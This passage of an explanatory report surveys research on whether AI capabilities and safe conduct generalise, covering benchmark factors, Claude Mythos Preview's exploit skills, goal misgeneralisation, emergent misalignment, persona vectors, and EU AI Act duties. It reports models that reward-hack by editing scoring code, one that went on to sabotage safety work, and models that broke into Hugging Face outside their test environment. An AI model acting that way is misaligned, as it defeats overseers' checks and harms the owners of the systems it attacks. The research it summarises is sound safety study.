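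Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used much more data, from over 4,000 open models. They found a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that larger models can do better on one benchmark while doing worse on another. This fits a mixture of general ability and skills specific to each test, and is hard to reconcile with a single ability that drives all performance.

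Krakauer argues that the common factor has begun to weaken. On four older benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% in the following six months and 64% after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. One would expect this decline if companies were now training their models on selected fields. But the 64% figure comes from only four models. By then the best models were close to full marks on some of the tests, so the remaining differences between them may have been largely chance, which weakens correlations. In Zhu's data from July 2026, which include newer and harder benchmarks, a common factor still accounts for 79% of the variance, so the weakening may have more to do with the older tests becoming too easy than with changes in the models.

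Krakauer also examined the correlations left after removing the common factor from five tests. Most were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he took as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But with five tests, this method gives an average of about −0.25 whatever the models are like. Removing a near-average of the five scores forces the remainders to add up to about zero, so if one is high, the others must on balance be low. The individual pairs are more informative. Hard mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs, which suggests that transfer or shared training is stronger within such pairs than between them.

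### Claude Mythos Preview

The disagreement about transfer became a practical one on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software and developing exploits, which are working ways to take advantage of them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of weaknesses in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts.

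Anthropic's researchers wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said also made the model better at fixing security weaknesses. If they are right, this is among the strongest evidence for the generality premise and also among the most worrying, because a company that only wanted to make a model better at programming would also have made it better at attacking software.

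Memorisation cannot explain the results, because Mythos Preview found weaknesses that nobody had known about, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. But this doesn't show how much it had practised finding other weaknesses, just as a proof of an open conjecture doesn't show how many other proofs a model has practised.

The jump therefore raised the suspicion that Anthropic had trained the model directly on security tasks. Such training would be a natural next step, because public software offers an almost unlimited supply of material and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, which is far easier than making one. Anthropic already had the equipment for training models to write software, and it could have turned the security exercises in its own safety tests into training tasks. On this view, enlarging a model brings broad but moderate improvement,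 and a sudden leap in one field is a sign that the developer trained for it.

Anthropic's wording leaves room for training on related tasks, because "these capabilities" refers to finding and exploiting unknown weaknesses, and "explicitly" narrows the claim further. The sentence would still be true if the model had practised repairing insecure programs, or had solved security puzzles as part of broad training in programming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's own assessment of the model, does not settle whether it did. It describes training on web text, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, followed by substantial further training to make the model a good assistant, but does not list the tasks used in that further training.

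Independent tests confirm the improvement. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving fast. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

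Most of those benchmarks measure how well models develop exploits. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding weaknesses. Earlier models were already good at this, and companies found many more weaknesses that spring partly because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use. Mythos Preview found just one minor weakness in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned.

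According to Epoch AI, an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 on security tasks, and the version that partners received in April was much stronger. Pretraining was probably over by the time of the early version, so much of the improvement seems to have come from later training. The model's size is therefore unlikely to explain all of its security ability. This evidence does not show whether the later training consisted of security tasks or of ordinary programming and reasoning.

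Other evidence could decide between transfer and direct training. The simplest would be a list of Anthropic's training tasks, with the share that involved security. Without one, outsiders could compare how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the previous trend in security and in general capability. Anthropic reported that it was ahead in general capability too. A similar lead in both would favour transfer, while a much larger lead in security would favour direct training. The most convincing test would be to train two copies of a model, one with all security tasks removed, and compare them, as Shao and colleagues did with translated sentences. Anthropic could do this itself, and other researchers could do a smaller version by training an open model only to write and repair ordinary software and measuring its security skills before and after.

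If the copy trained without security tasks turned out nearly as dangerous, companies could not avoid such abilities by choosing training tasks carefully, and would have to test for them in every model that programs well. If it turned out far weaker, companies could avoid the abilities by leaving out security tasks, but anyone else with a good open model and security exercises could train them in.

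### Language models that control robots

Robotics is a cleaner test than computer security, because moving a body has much less in common with writing programs than finding faults in them does. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the tasks in new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

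Five practice runs are far fewer than reinforcement learning usually needs, and they did not change the model's weights. Whatever the model learned carried over through its notes and code. If OpenAI had not already trained the model extensively on robots, the result fits the generality premise well, because the premise allows a little task-specific training.

Language models have also overtaken systems built specifically to control robots. In November 2026 they held first and second place in an index of robot-control systems, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The index rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous twelve. Tasks that require precision saw no measurable progress during those twelve months, but the leading system's odds of success on them then rose 21-fold. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that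 most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) links the improvement to spatial reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it showed the model designing three-dimensional objects on a computer, including a house and a car transmission. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm, which painted the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, impressively by the fifth version. If OpenAI had trained Astra mainly to use design software, its skill with the arm would be transfer to a very different task. But the employee worked on robotics, and a company with a robotics team may well have included robot tasks in the training. As with Mythos Preview, the details of the training are not public.

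### Time horizons

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. This measure has a related limitation, because a task's length is the time it takes people, and the model may need far less. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

Longer tasks are harder partly because they contain more steps, and a model has to notice and correct its mistakes along the way. Those skills could be useful in almost any job. Ho and colleagues found that their single capability number, calculated from ordinary benchmarks, predicted 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's earlier time horizons. So time horizons seem to follow general progress. But that progress could come from more training in every field, as the common factor could.

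METR's tasks are biased towards software with checkable answers, where direct training works best. So a model could reach a horizon of 27 hours by practising on very many programming tasks and still fail at two hours of work in a field where nobody can score the result automatically.

METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though it could not measure this as exactly as on tasks that are easy to score. Hard-to-score tasks provide better evidence about transfer, because developers have trouble using reinforcement learning on answers they can't score reliably. But developers could still have trained models on such tasks directly, using ratings from people or other models as the score.

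## 2021 to 2026: Whether goals and safe conduct carry over with ability

People use current models for many tasks that nobody tested before release, whether the models' breadth comes from transfer or from direct training. The danger depends on whether a model's skills and safe conduct both carry over to those tasks. If its honesty and caution transfer along with its skills, it will probably behave well. If its skills do not transfer, it will fail at the task, which can cause accidents but usually limits the damage. A model is more dangerous if it keeps its skills but not the conduct its developers intended, and Ngo's path to catastrophe depends on this combination.

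In their 2024 paper, Ngo and colleagues explained why better skills do not solve this problem. They imagined a system with one part that predicts the outcomes of its actions and another that scores those outcomes. Improving the first part makes the system less clumsy. But if the second part scores the wrong outcomes highly, the same improvement makes the system better at bringing them about.

### An agent that ran past the coin

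Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Their best-known agent plays CoinRun, a simple video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent has to learn to play instead of memorising sequences of moves. During training, the researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test, they put it in random reachable places. The agent still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

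A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports results for an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even an agent that ignores coins runs into many of them by accident. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent's behaviour fitted two goals, moving right and reaching the wall. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The training method also uses a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each position. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a coin's presence didn't noticeably change them. Although the reward was correct, training had produced two different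 wrong targets in one system, moving right for the agent and reaching the wall for the critic.

Running right had always led to the coin in training, so the agent was never penalised for it. Langosco and colleagues argued that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a substitute goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. Most realistic problems meet both conditions. The agent may then learn the substitute because it is simpler or offers more frequent feedback. Langosco and colleagues compared this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love.

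The CoinRun agent went for the coin far more often when the researchers placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. In the original training, thousands of different layouts had taught the agent to play well anywhere, but it had not learned that the coin was the goal because the coin's position never varied.

This fix works only if the designers know what to vary, and sometimes it takes much more variation. In another experiment, the agent was a mouse in a maze with cheese in the upper right corner. The researchers moved the cheese within a region near that corner, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

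### A language model that asked "What's 6?"

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar failure without any reinforcement learning in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt told Gopher to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the values of any unknown variables, then giving the answer once all were known. It included ten example conversations, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied "6".

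In all ten examples, a question came before the answer, so the examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first". Gopher applied both its arithmetic and the unwanted habit of asking first to the new case. Shah and colleagues call this habit a goal because they use the word for any task that the system's behaviour can be seen as performing well, whether or not the system represents the task internally or desires to pursue it. Their example shows that a wrong pattern can survive correct training, but it is not evidence that Gopher planned anything.

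More diverse training data would probably have prevented the mistake. Shah and colleagues recommended it, but they warned that developers would have trouble anticipating every kind of diversity that matters. Many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major war. They imagined an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and always booked restaurants. Once the pandemic began, it might keep booking them and even talk her out of a video call.

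Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to go wrong, and acknowledged that these provide little evidence about how often goal misgeneralisation happens in practice.

### Soares and Millidge on which carries further

Nate Soares, who worked at MIRI, argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that such failures will be typical once systems become general enough. He expects some AI system to start generalising so well that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering, with little training for its most impressive feats. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He predicts that the system's alignment, meaning that it does what people intend, will not generalise along with its abilities.

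His main evidence is human evolution. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both helped them reproduce. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they even invented condoms to prevent it.

Soares also gives a reason to expect ability to carry over better than alignment. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, because those lessons share a logical structure, much as the laws of arithmetic apply to both apples and money. Almost any kind of training therefore makes a system more competent. But a competent system can aim at almost anything, and nothing comparable brings its aims closer to ours. It also has the same incentive to stay switched on as Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which works against any training to accept shutdown. *Some reasons alignment doesn't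 generalise well* argues that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and that this helps "acting smart" generalise more than it helps "acting aligned with human values".

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, took the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He starts from the general rule that judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and far more people can criticise an outcome than bring it about. Young children can tell when things are not going their way, even in new situations, long before they can do much about it. The same is true in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward model, which scores a language model's answers, is often a small and simple addition to a much larger network.

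Millidge adds that people discuss values constantly, so language models learn a good deal about them from ordinary text. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine, but there is no such easy remedy for being unsure how to achieve something. He admits that a capable system might find flaws in a reward model if it optimises against it directly, and that he does not fully understand how to instil values in the part of a system that acts without explicit planning.

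Millidge and Soares are partly addressing different questions, since Millidge's reasons concern a system's ability to tell good outcomes from bad ones, while Soares is concerned with what the system will work towards. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that a system can receive information about bad outcomes and still not change its conduct. An agent in a simulated world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe every penalty it received.

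The CoinRun critic poses a problem for Millidge's argument, because it was the part of the system that evaluated outcomes and it too ignored the coin. But it was trained only on a video game, whereas a language model is trained on a large amount of text about human values.

Soares's analogy also has weaknesses. One reader replied that AI development will resemble evolution in some ways but not others, and that any solution to the alignment problem will rely on a difference between them. Another pointed out that evolution selects behaviour directly, while developers of some AI systems can build a model of the world, a goal and a plan separately. That reader thought this separation should help alignment generalise, but not nearly enough.

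Test scores provide some indirect evidence. In the studies of ability described earlier, a single factor accounted for 75 to 90% of the differences between models. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, reports a similar analysis of tests of conduct, such as honesty and resistance to cheating, using OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The first component accounted for 28.2% of the differences, compared with 15 to 21% expected by chance. Good conduct in one test therefore predicts conduct in another to some extent, but much less than skill in one subject predicts skill in another. This fits Soares's picture of a strong pull towards competence and a weak one towards good behaviour. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and different numbers of tests.

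*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a mostly pessimistic review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them. Good judgement is more useful when someone can act on it before the system acts.

Nobody can yet test Soares's prediction in full, because it concerns systems more general than those he had seen. He admitted that people who doubt it now may keep doubting it until it is too late. But researchers can test a weaker version by training a model's conduct on one kind of task and seeing how it behaves on others.

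### From insecure code to harmful answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad conduct can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they took models that had already received safety training and fine-tuned them on examples in which the assistant's answers contained code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful responses to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

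Two control experiments help explain this result. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that was presented as educational did not change either. An assistant that gives a student an example of a security flaw on request is being helpful. An assistant that provides the same code without such a request appears to be harming the people it works for, and the models seem to have learned something closer to that behavior than to a programming habit.

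Jagadeesh and colleagues later measured how far such damage spreads. They fine-tuned an OpenAI model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and scored its behaviour on scales from 0 to 1. Its scores on two health tests fell by 0.35 and 0.30. Its scores outside medicine fell at least as much, by 0.36 on a general misalignment test based on Betley and colleagues' work and by 0.46 on questions about matters such as its own goals.

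The leading explanation is that models learn characters, or personas, as well as skills. Marks and colleagues argued in 2026 that pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many characters, because its training text comes from many kinds of writer, and that later training selects one character, a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on harmful answers would then favour a different character, who also behaves badly in other conversations.

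Two studies of models' internal activity support this account. Wang and colleagues found patterns that correspond to toxic personas, and strengthening these patterns made misaligned behaviour more common across many tasks. Dupré la Tour found that training on bad advice had suppressed features linked to giving advice and explanations, and that reactivating these features restored much better behaviour. Both studies changed the internal activity and then observed the effect, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's safety training. Some erosion is plausible, but erosion alone does not explain why the educational examples did so little harm.

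If traits have recognisable internal patterns, developers may be able to monitor them. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes persona vectors, which researchers find by comparing a model's internal activity with and without a trait such as sycophancy. They can then use the vector to increase or reduce the trait, though it does not capture everything the model represents about a complex idea such as evil. Qureshi also describes how bad traits can pass unnoticed from larger models to the cheaper ones that companies often train on their text. Deleting the visibly bad outputs may not be enough, because a trait can survive in subtler patterns and reappear in the smaller model.

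### When cheating on tests spreads

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples deliberately. But a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that similar damage can begin with reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. For instance, a model asked to improve a program that detects abusive comments might change the scoring code to always report a high score. Reinforcement learning then makes such cheating more likely, because the training algorithm receives only the score.

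The Anthropic researchers trained a model on documents that described such tricks, and then gave it reinforcement learning tasks where the tricks would work. It reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety work, although nobody had rewarded it for sabotage.

This matters for the large-scale training described in the previous section because some of the programs that score the tasks will have flaws. However, the experiment taught the model about the tricks in advance, which made cheating easier to learn than usual.

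One remedy is inoculation prompting, introduced by Wichers and colleagues in 2025, in which the training prompt includes an instruction to misbehave. The model is then less likely to misbehave later, when prompts don't include that instruction. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a version of this method also reduced the spread from reward hacking to other misconduct. As with the educational code, this may be because cheating on request doesn't imply that the assistant is dishonest. Inoculation limits how far the bad behaviour spreads, but developers still have to repair the scoring to stop rewarding it.

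### Good conduct can spread too

If bad examples in one field can change a model's behaviour everywhere, good examples might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by rewarding a model for good conduct in conversations about health. In one conversation, a user writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease could not find a study the assistant had supposedly cited. The model earned reward for plainly retracting the claim and offering only statements the user could check.

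These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model had the same training, except that ordinary tasks replaced the health conversations. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and 14 of those improvements were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on one test. The table gives some of the scores, with 1 as the best possible.

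| Test | Comparison model | Trained on good conduct in health |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible programming tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about its goals and behaviour | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment test | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The programming result is the most striking, because correcting a claim about turmeric has little in common with refusing to cheat on a software test. A score of 0.400 is still poor. The difference on the general misalignment test was small enough to be due to chance.

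Other experiments help rule out simpler explanations. Good-conduct training that left out health and science still improved behaviour on health tests, so the transfer did not depend on using health as the training subject. In a version that covered many fields, the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of good conduct, and the benefits disappeared. The benefits therefore came from rewarding good conduct, and reading about difficult situations was not enough to produce them.

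More frequent refusals explain part of the improvement but not most of it. The model trained on many fields refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. On questions that both models answered, the model trained on many fields still did better in 19 of 20 tests.

A model may recognise a test and behave better because of it, so Jagadeesh and colleagues looked separately at 16 tests built from real use of OpenAI's products. The model trained on many fields did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 percentage points, against 9.1 across all 53 tests. Good conduct seems to carry over to real use, though perhaps less than the full set of tests suggests.

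The training may also protect a model against later corruption. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model trained on good conduct lost 0.08 points on the general misalignment test, while the unprotected model mentioned above lost 0.36. But the unprotected model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might provide some of the same protection.

Another OpenAI experiment, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), had a much less encouraging result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents about AI systems that face a temptation and behave well, a second copy on documents about systems that give in, and a third on neither. All three then received ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and related questions. On multiple-choice questions resembling the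 stories, they ranked in the expected order. In realistic conversations, the first two copies behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, the average differences disappeared.

The most obvious of several differences between the two experiments is that one rewarded a model for behaving well and the other had it read about good behaviour. OpenAI suggested that 340 million tokens of such text might not have been enough, or that reading either kind of story made alignment problems more prominent to the model.

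These findings weaken the strongest form of Soares's claim for today's models, since good conduct in one field can improve conduct in very different ones. They do not show that good conduct would persist in a much more capable system that had a reason to resist correction. They also mostly concern broad tendencies such as honesty, whereas many tasks require a model to work out which particular action is safe.

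### Why the safe action is harder to learn

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour may transfer to new tasks less well than ability because it depends on the task in a more complicated way. Their explanation does not assume hidden goals, and it applies even to a system that has learned to be perfectly safe on every training task.

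They express the difficulty with a Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply the output of a function can change when its input changes:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{V_1 \neq V_2} \frac{\lVert f(V_1) - f(V_2) \rVert}{\lVert V_1 - V_2 \rVert}$$

- $f$ is the function. Here its input is a description of a task and its output is the best way to control a machine for that task.
- $V_1$ and $V_2$ are any two different inputs.
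- $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ measures the size of a difference.
- $\sup$ means the largest value that the fraction reaches or comes arbitrarily close to.

Suppose a system has learned the right control setting for a task at distance 0.1 from a new one. If the Lipschitz constant is 1, the right setting for the new task differs by at most 0.1. If the constant is 20, it may differ by as much as 2, so knowing the first setting helps little in finding the second. Functions with a high constant are generally harder to learn from limited examples.

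A boat that has to stay on course shows why safety can raise the constant. At each step, 10% of its distance from the course remains, and wind adds a new push. The controller can steer back by $k$ times the current distance. The task sets a number $q$ between 0 and 1 for how much being off course matters compared with the effort of steering. The table gives the best value of $k$ for two controllers. The unsafe one is designed for random wind that averages out, and the safe one is designed for the worst possible wind of a given total strength.

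| $q$ | Best $k$, random wind | Best $k$, worst wind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.033 |
| 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.067 |
| 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

In random wind, 90% of the error disappears at the next step anyway, so steering gains little and the best $k$ rises slowly. The worst wind keeps pushing in the same direction, so what remains of each push adds to the next, and cancelling the remainder is worthwhile almost as soon as being off course matters at all. At its steepest, the safe setting changes about 11 times as fast as the unsafe one. A straight line between the right settings for $q = 0$ and $q = 1$ would be much further off at $q = 0.09$ for the safe controller than for the unsafe one.

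Slutzky and colleagues proved a general result for machines with many interacting parts:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\geq\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A \rVert \left(2 + 4 \lVert B \rVert^2 \lVert R^{-1} \rVert\right)} \; \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

- $K_{\text{safe}}$ and $K_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the functions that turn a task into the best safe or unsafe controller.
- $\lVert A \rVert$ measures how much of the machine's current state carries over to the next step. For the boat it is 0.1.
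- $\lVert B \rVert$ measures how strongly the controls affect the machine.
- $\lVert R^{-1} \rVert$ is larger when control takes less effort. For the boat, this and $\lVert B \rVert$ are both 1.
- $\alpha$ is a number up to 1 that measures how far these extremes occur in the same part of the machine. With only one part, it is 1.

For the boat, the formula guarantees a ratio of only about 1.7, while the true ratio is 11. If 20% of the boat's error remained at each step, the true ratio would be 6, but the formula would guarantee only 0.83, which is too low to establish that the safe controller is harder to learn. The theorem also requires several technical conditions. In simulations, Slutzky and colleagues consistently estimated ratios above one, even where the conditions did not hold or the formula gave a number below one.

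### Three experiments with safe and unsafe teachers

The researchers then trained neural networks to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. They trained each network on some tasks and measured how closely it matched its teacher on others.

The first experiment used a simulated linear system like the one in the theorem, but with ten variables instead of the boat's one. In the second, a small simulated drone with four rotors had to fly to a given position. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes in the air, and another could withstand a hostile force of up to a fifth of the drone's weight. The student practised on 30 target positions and was then tested on 10 new ones.

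The third experiment is closest to how companies use language models. An agent had to create and update customer records in a web application. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules in its prompt. For example, the rules required it to notify the user before saving personal information and to warn about a phone number with the wrong number of digits. The student was a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. It was trained on 24 types of task and tested on six new ones. It never received the rules, so it had to infer them from the teacher's behaviour.

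The table gives the students' errors as percentages. For the linear system and the quadcopter, the error is the average squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's, relative to the squared size of the teacher's action. For customer records, it is the share of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

| Experiment | Teacher | Practised tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
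| Linear system | Safe | 0.02 | 40.2 |
| Linear system | Unsafe | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoiding cubes | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, resisting a force | 0.01 | 1.9 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.003 | 0.2 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In each experiment, the students of safe and unsafe teachers made similarly small errors on practised tasks, but the students of safe teachers did much worse on new ones. The customer-record agent shows this most clearly. On new tasks, its error hardly rose when it had learned only to do the work, but rose by more than nine percentage points when it had also learned to do the work safely. A developer who tested it only on practised types of task would have missed the difference.

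The numbers measure how badly a student copied its teacher, not how much harm it would do. A drone can deviate slightly from its teacher's path and still miss every cube. All the students learned by imitation, which transferred worse than reinforcement learning in some of the earlier experiments. Giving the customer-record agent the seven rules might have helped a great deal, and a larger model might have inferred them better. The experiments therefore do not show that today's leading models have the same gap.

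The results are still compatible with those of Jagadeesh and colleagues. A model can become more honest in every field and still fail to give a warning when a particular phone number calls for one. Giving that warning requires an understanding of what can go wrong in the new task, which a general tendency to be careful does not provide. Millidge's advice to treat uncertain outcomes as bad would help in some cases, but a drone that treated every unfamiliar region as forbidden might never reach its target. Slutzky and colleagues doubt that more training on a limited set of tasks will be enough. They suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relation between them.

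### A hypothetical test on real systems

Suppose a developer trains a model to find weaknesses in simulated computer systems by breaking into them. In a later test, the developer tells the model that everything is simulated, but someone has accidentally connected it to the internet. Its skills would also work on real systems. A careful model would stop when it found evidence that a target was real, while a reckless one would continue.

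If the model carried on attacking a real target, its failure would resemble the CoinRun agent's. If every target in training was simulated, attacking any target would have earned the same reward as attacking only simulated ones, so training would not have favoured the behaviour the developer wanted. The model might instead carry on because it had learned to trust its instructions too much. Neither explanation requires a hidden, long-term goal of the kind that worries Ngo and Soares.

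## 2021 to 2026: General-purpose models in law, and objections to the focus on them

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models acted on their own, outside OpenAI's test environment. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Act already had rules for such models, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August.

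### From foundation models to a legal category

The category behind these rules took shape in 2021, when more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford University, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They used "foundation model" for a model, such as BERT or GPT-3, that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The name implies that the model is an unfinished base for others to build on. The report also warned of homogenisation, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains as a danger of shared weaknesses. If a hospital, a bank and a school all build on one model, a single flaw in it may affect all three.

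The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, also from 2021, instead sorted AI systems by their intended use. The final law still does this for most systems. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. A company that sells software for sorting job applications can list most of what might go wrong. The software might reject qualified women, misread foreign degrees or reveal applicants' personal details, and the company can test for each problem before selling the software.

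A company that sells access to a language model cannot write such a list, because its customers may use the model for almost anything. Lawmakers therefore added rules that apply to the model itself, whatever people use it for. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) called this a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance, but doubted whether the rules would be enforceable and stay up to date.

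### The definition and the two compute thresholds

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many other systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the model is sold, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. It does not depend on how the model became general, so a model trained separately on three hundred tasks would qualify, as would one that transferred its skills to new tasks.

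"Significant generality" is too vague for a company to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that it is not feasible to list the abilities a model must have to count. The Commission instead looks at training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training, because providers can estimate it fairly easily. For language models, a common estimate is

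$$C \approx 6ND$$

- $C$ is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.
- $N$ is the number of parameters in the model.
- $D$ is the number of tokens in its training.

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute $C$ exceeds $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from a text description. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so it would just qualify.

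The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and allows exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used $10^{24}$ FLOP to train it, while a smaller model is general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

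Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3 ties this risk to high-impact capabilities, which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the leading general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, about thirty times as much as GPT-3's. The Commission can also designate a model that used less as having systemic risk.

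The definition is relative, so it suits some dangers poorly. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is still dangerous after a better one comes out. The compute threshold stays fixed unless the Commission changes it, but it does not account for improvements made after training. For example, a new harness greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 without further training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market. It also allows the Commission to consider a model's autonomy and tools when deciding whether to designate it.

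### Duties and enforcement in late 2026

The table combines the main duties in Article 53 and Article 55 with those in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Model | What its provider must do |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Document its training, testing and evaluation for the authorities; explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
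| A general-purpose model with systemic risk | All of the above; notify the Commission; evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its hardware against intruders |

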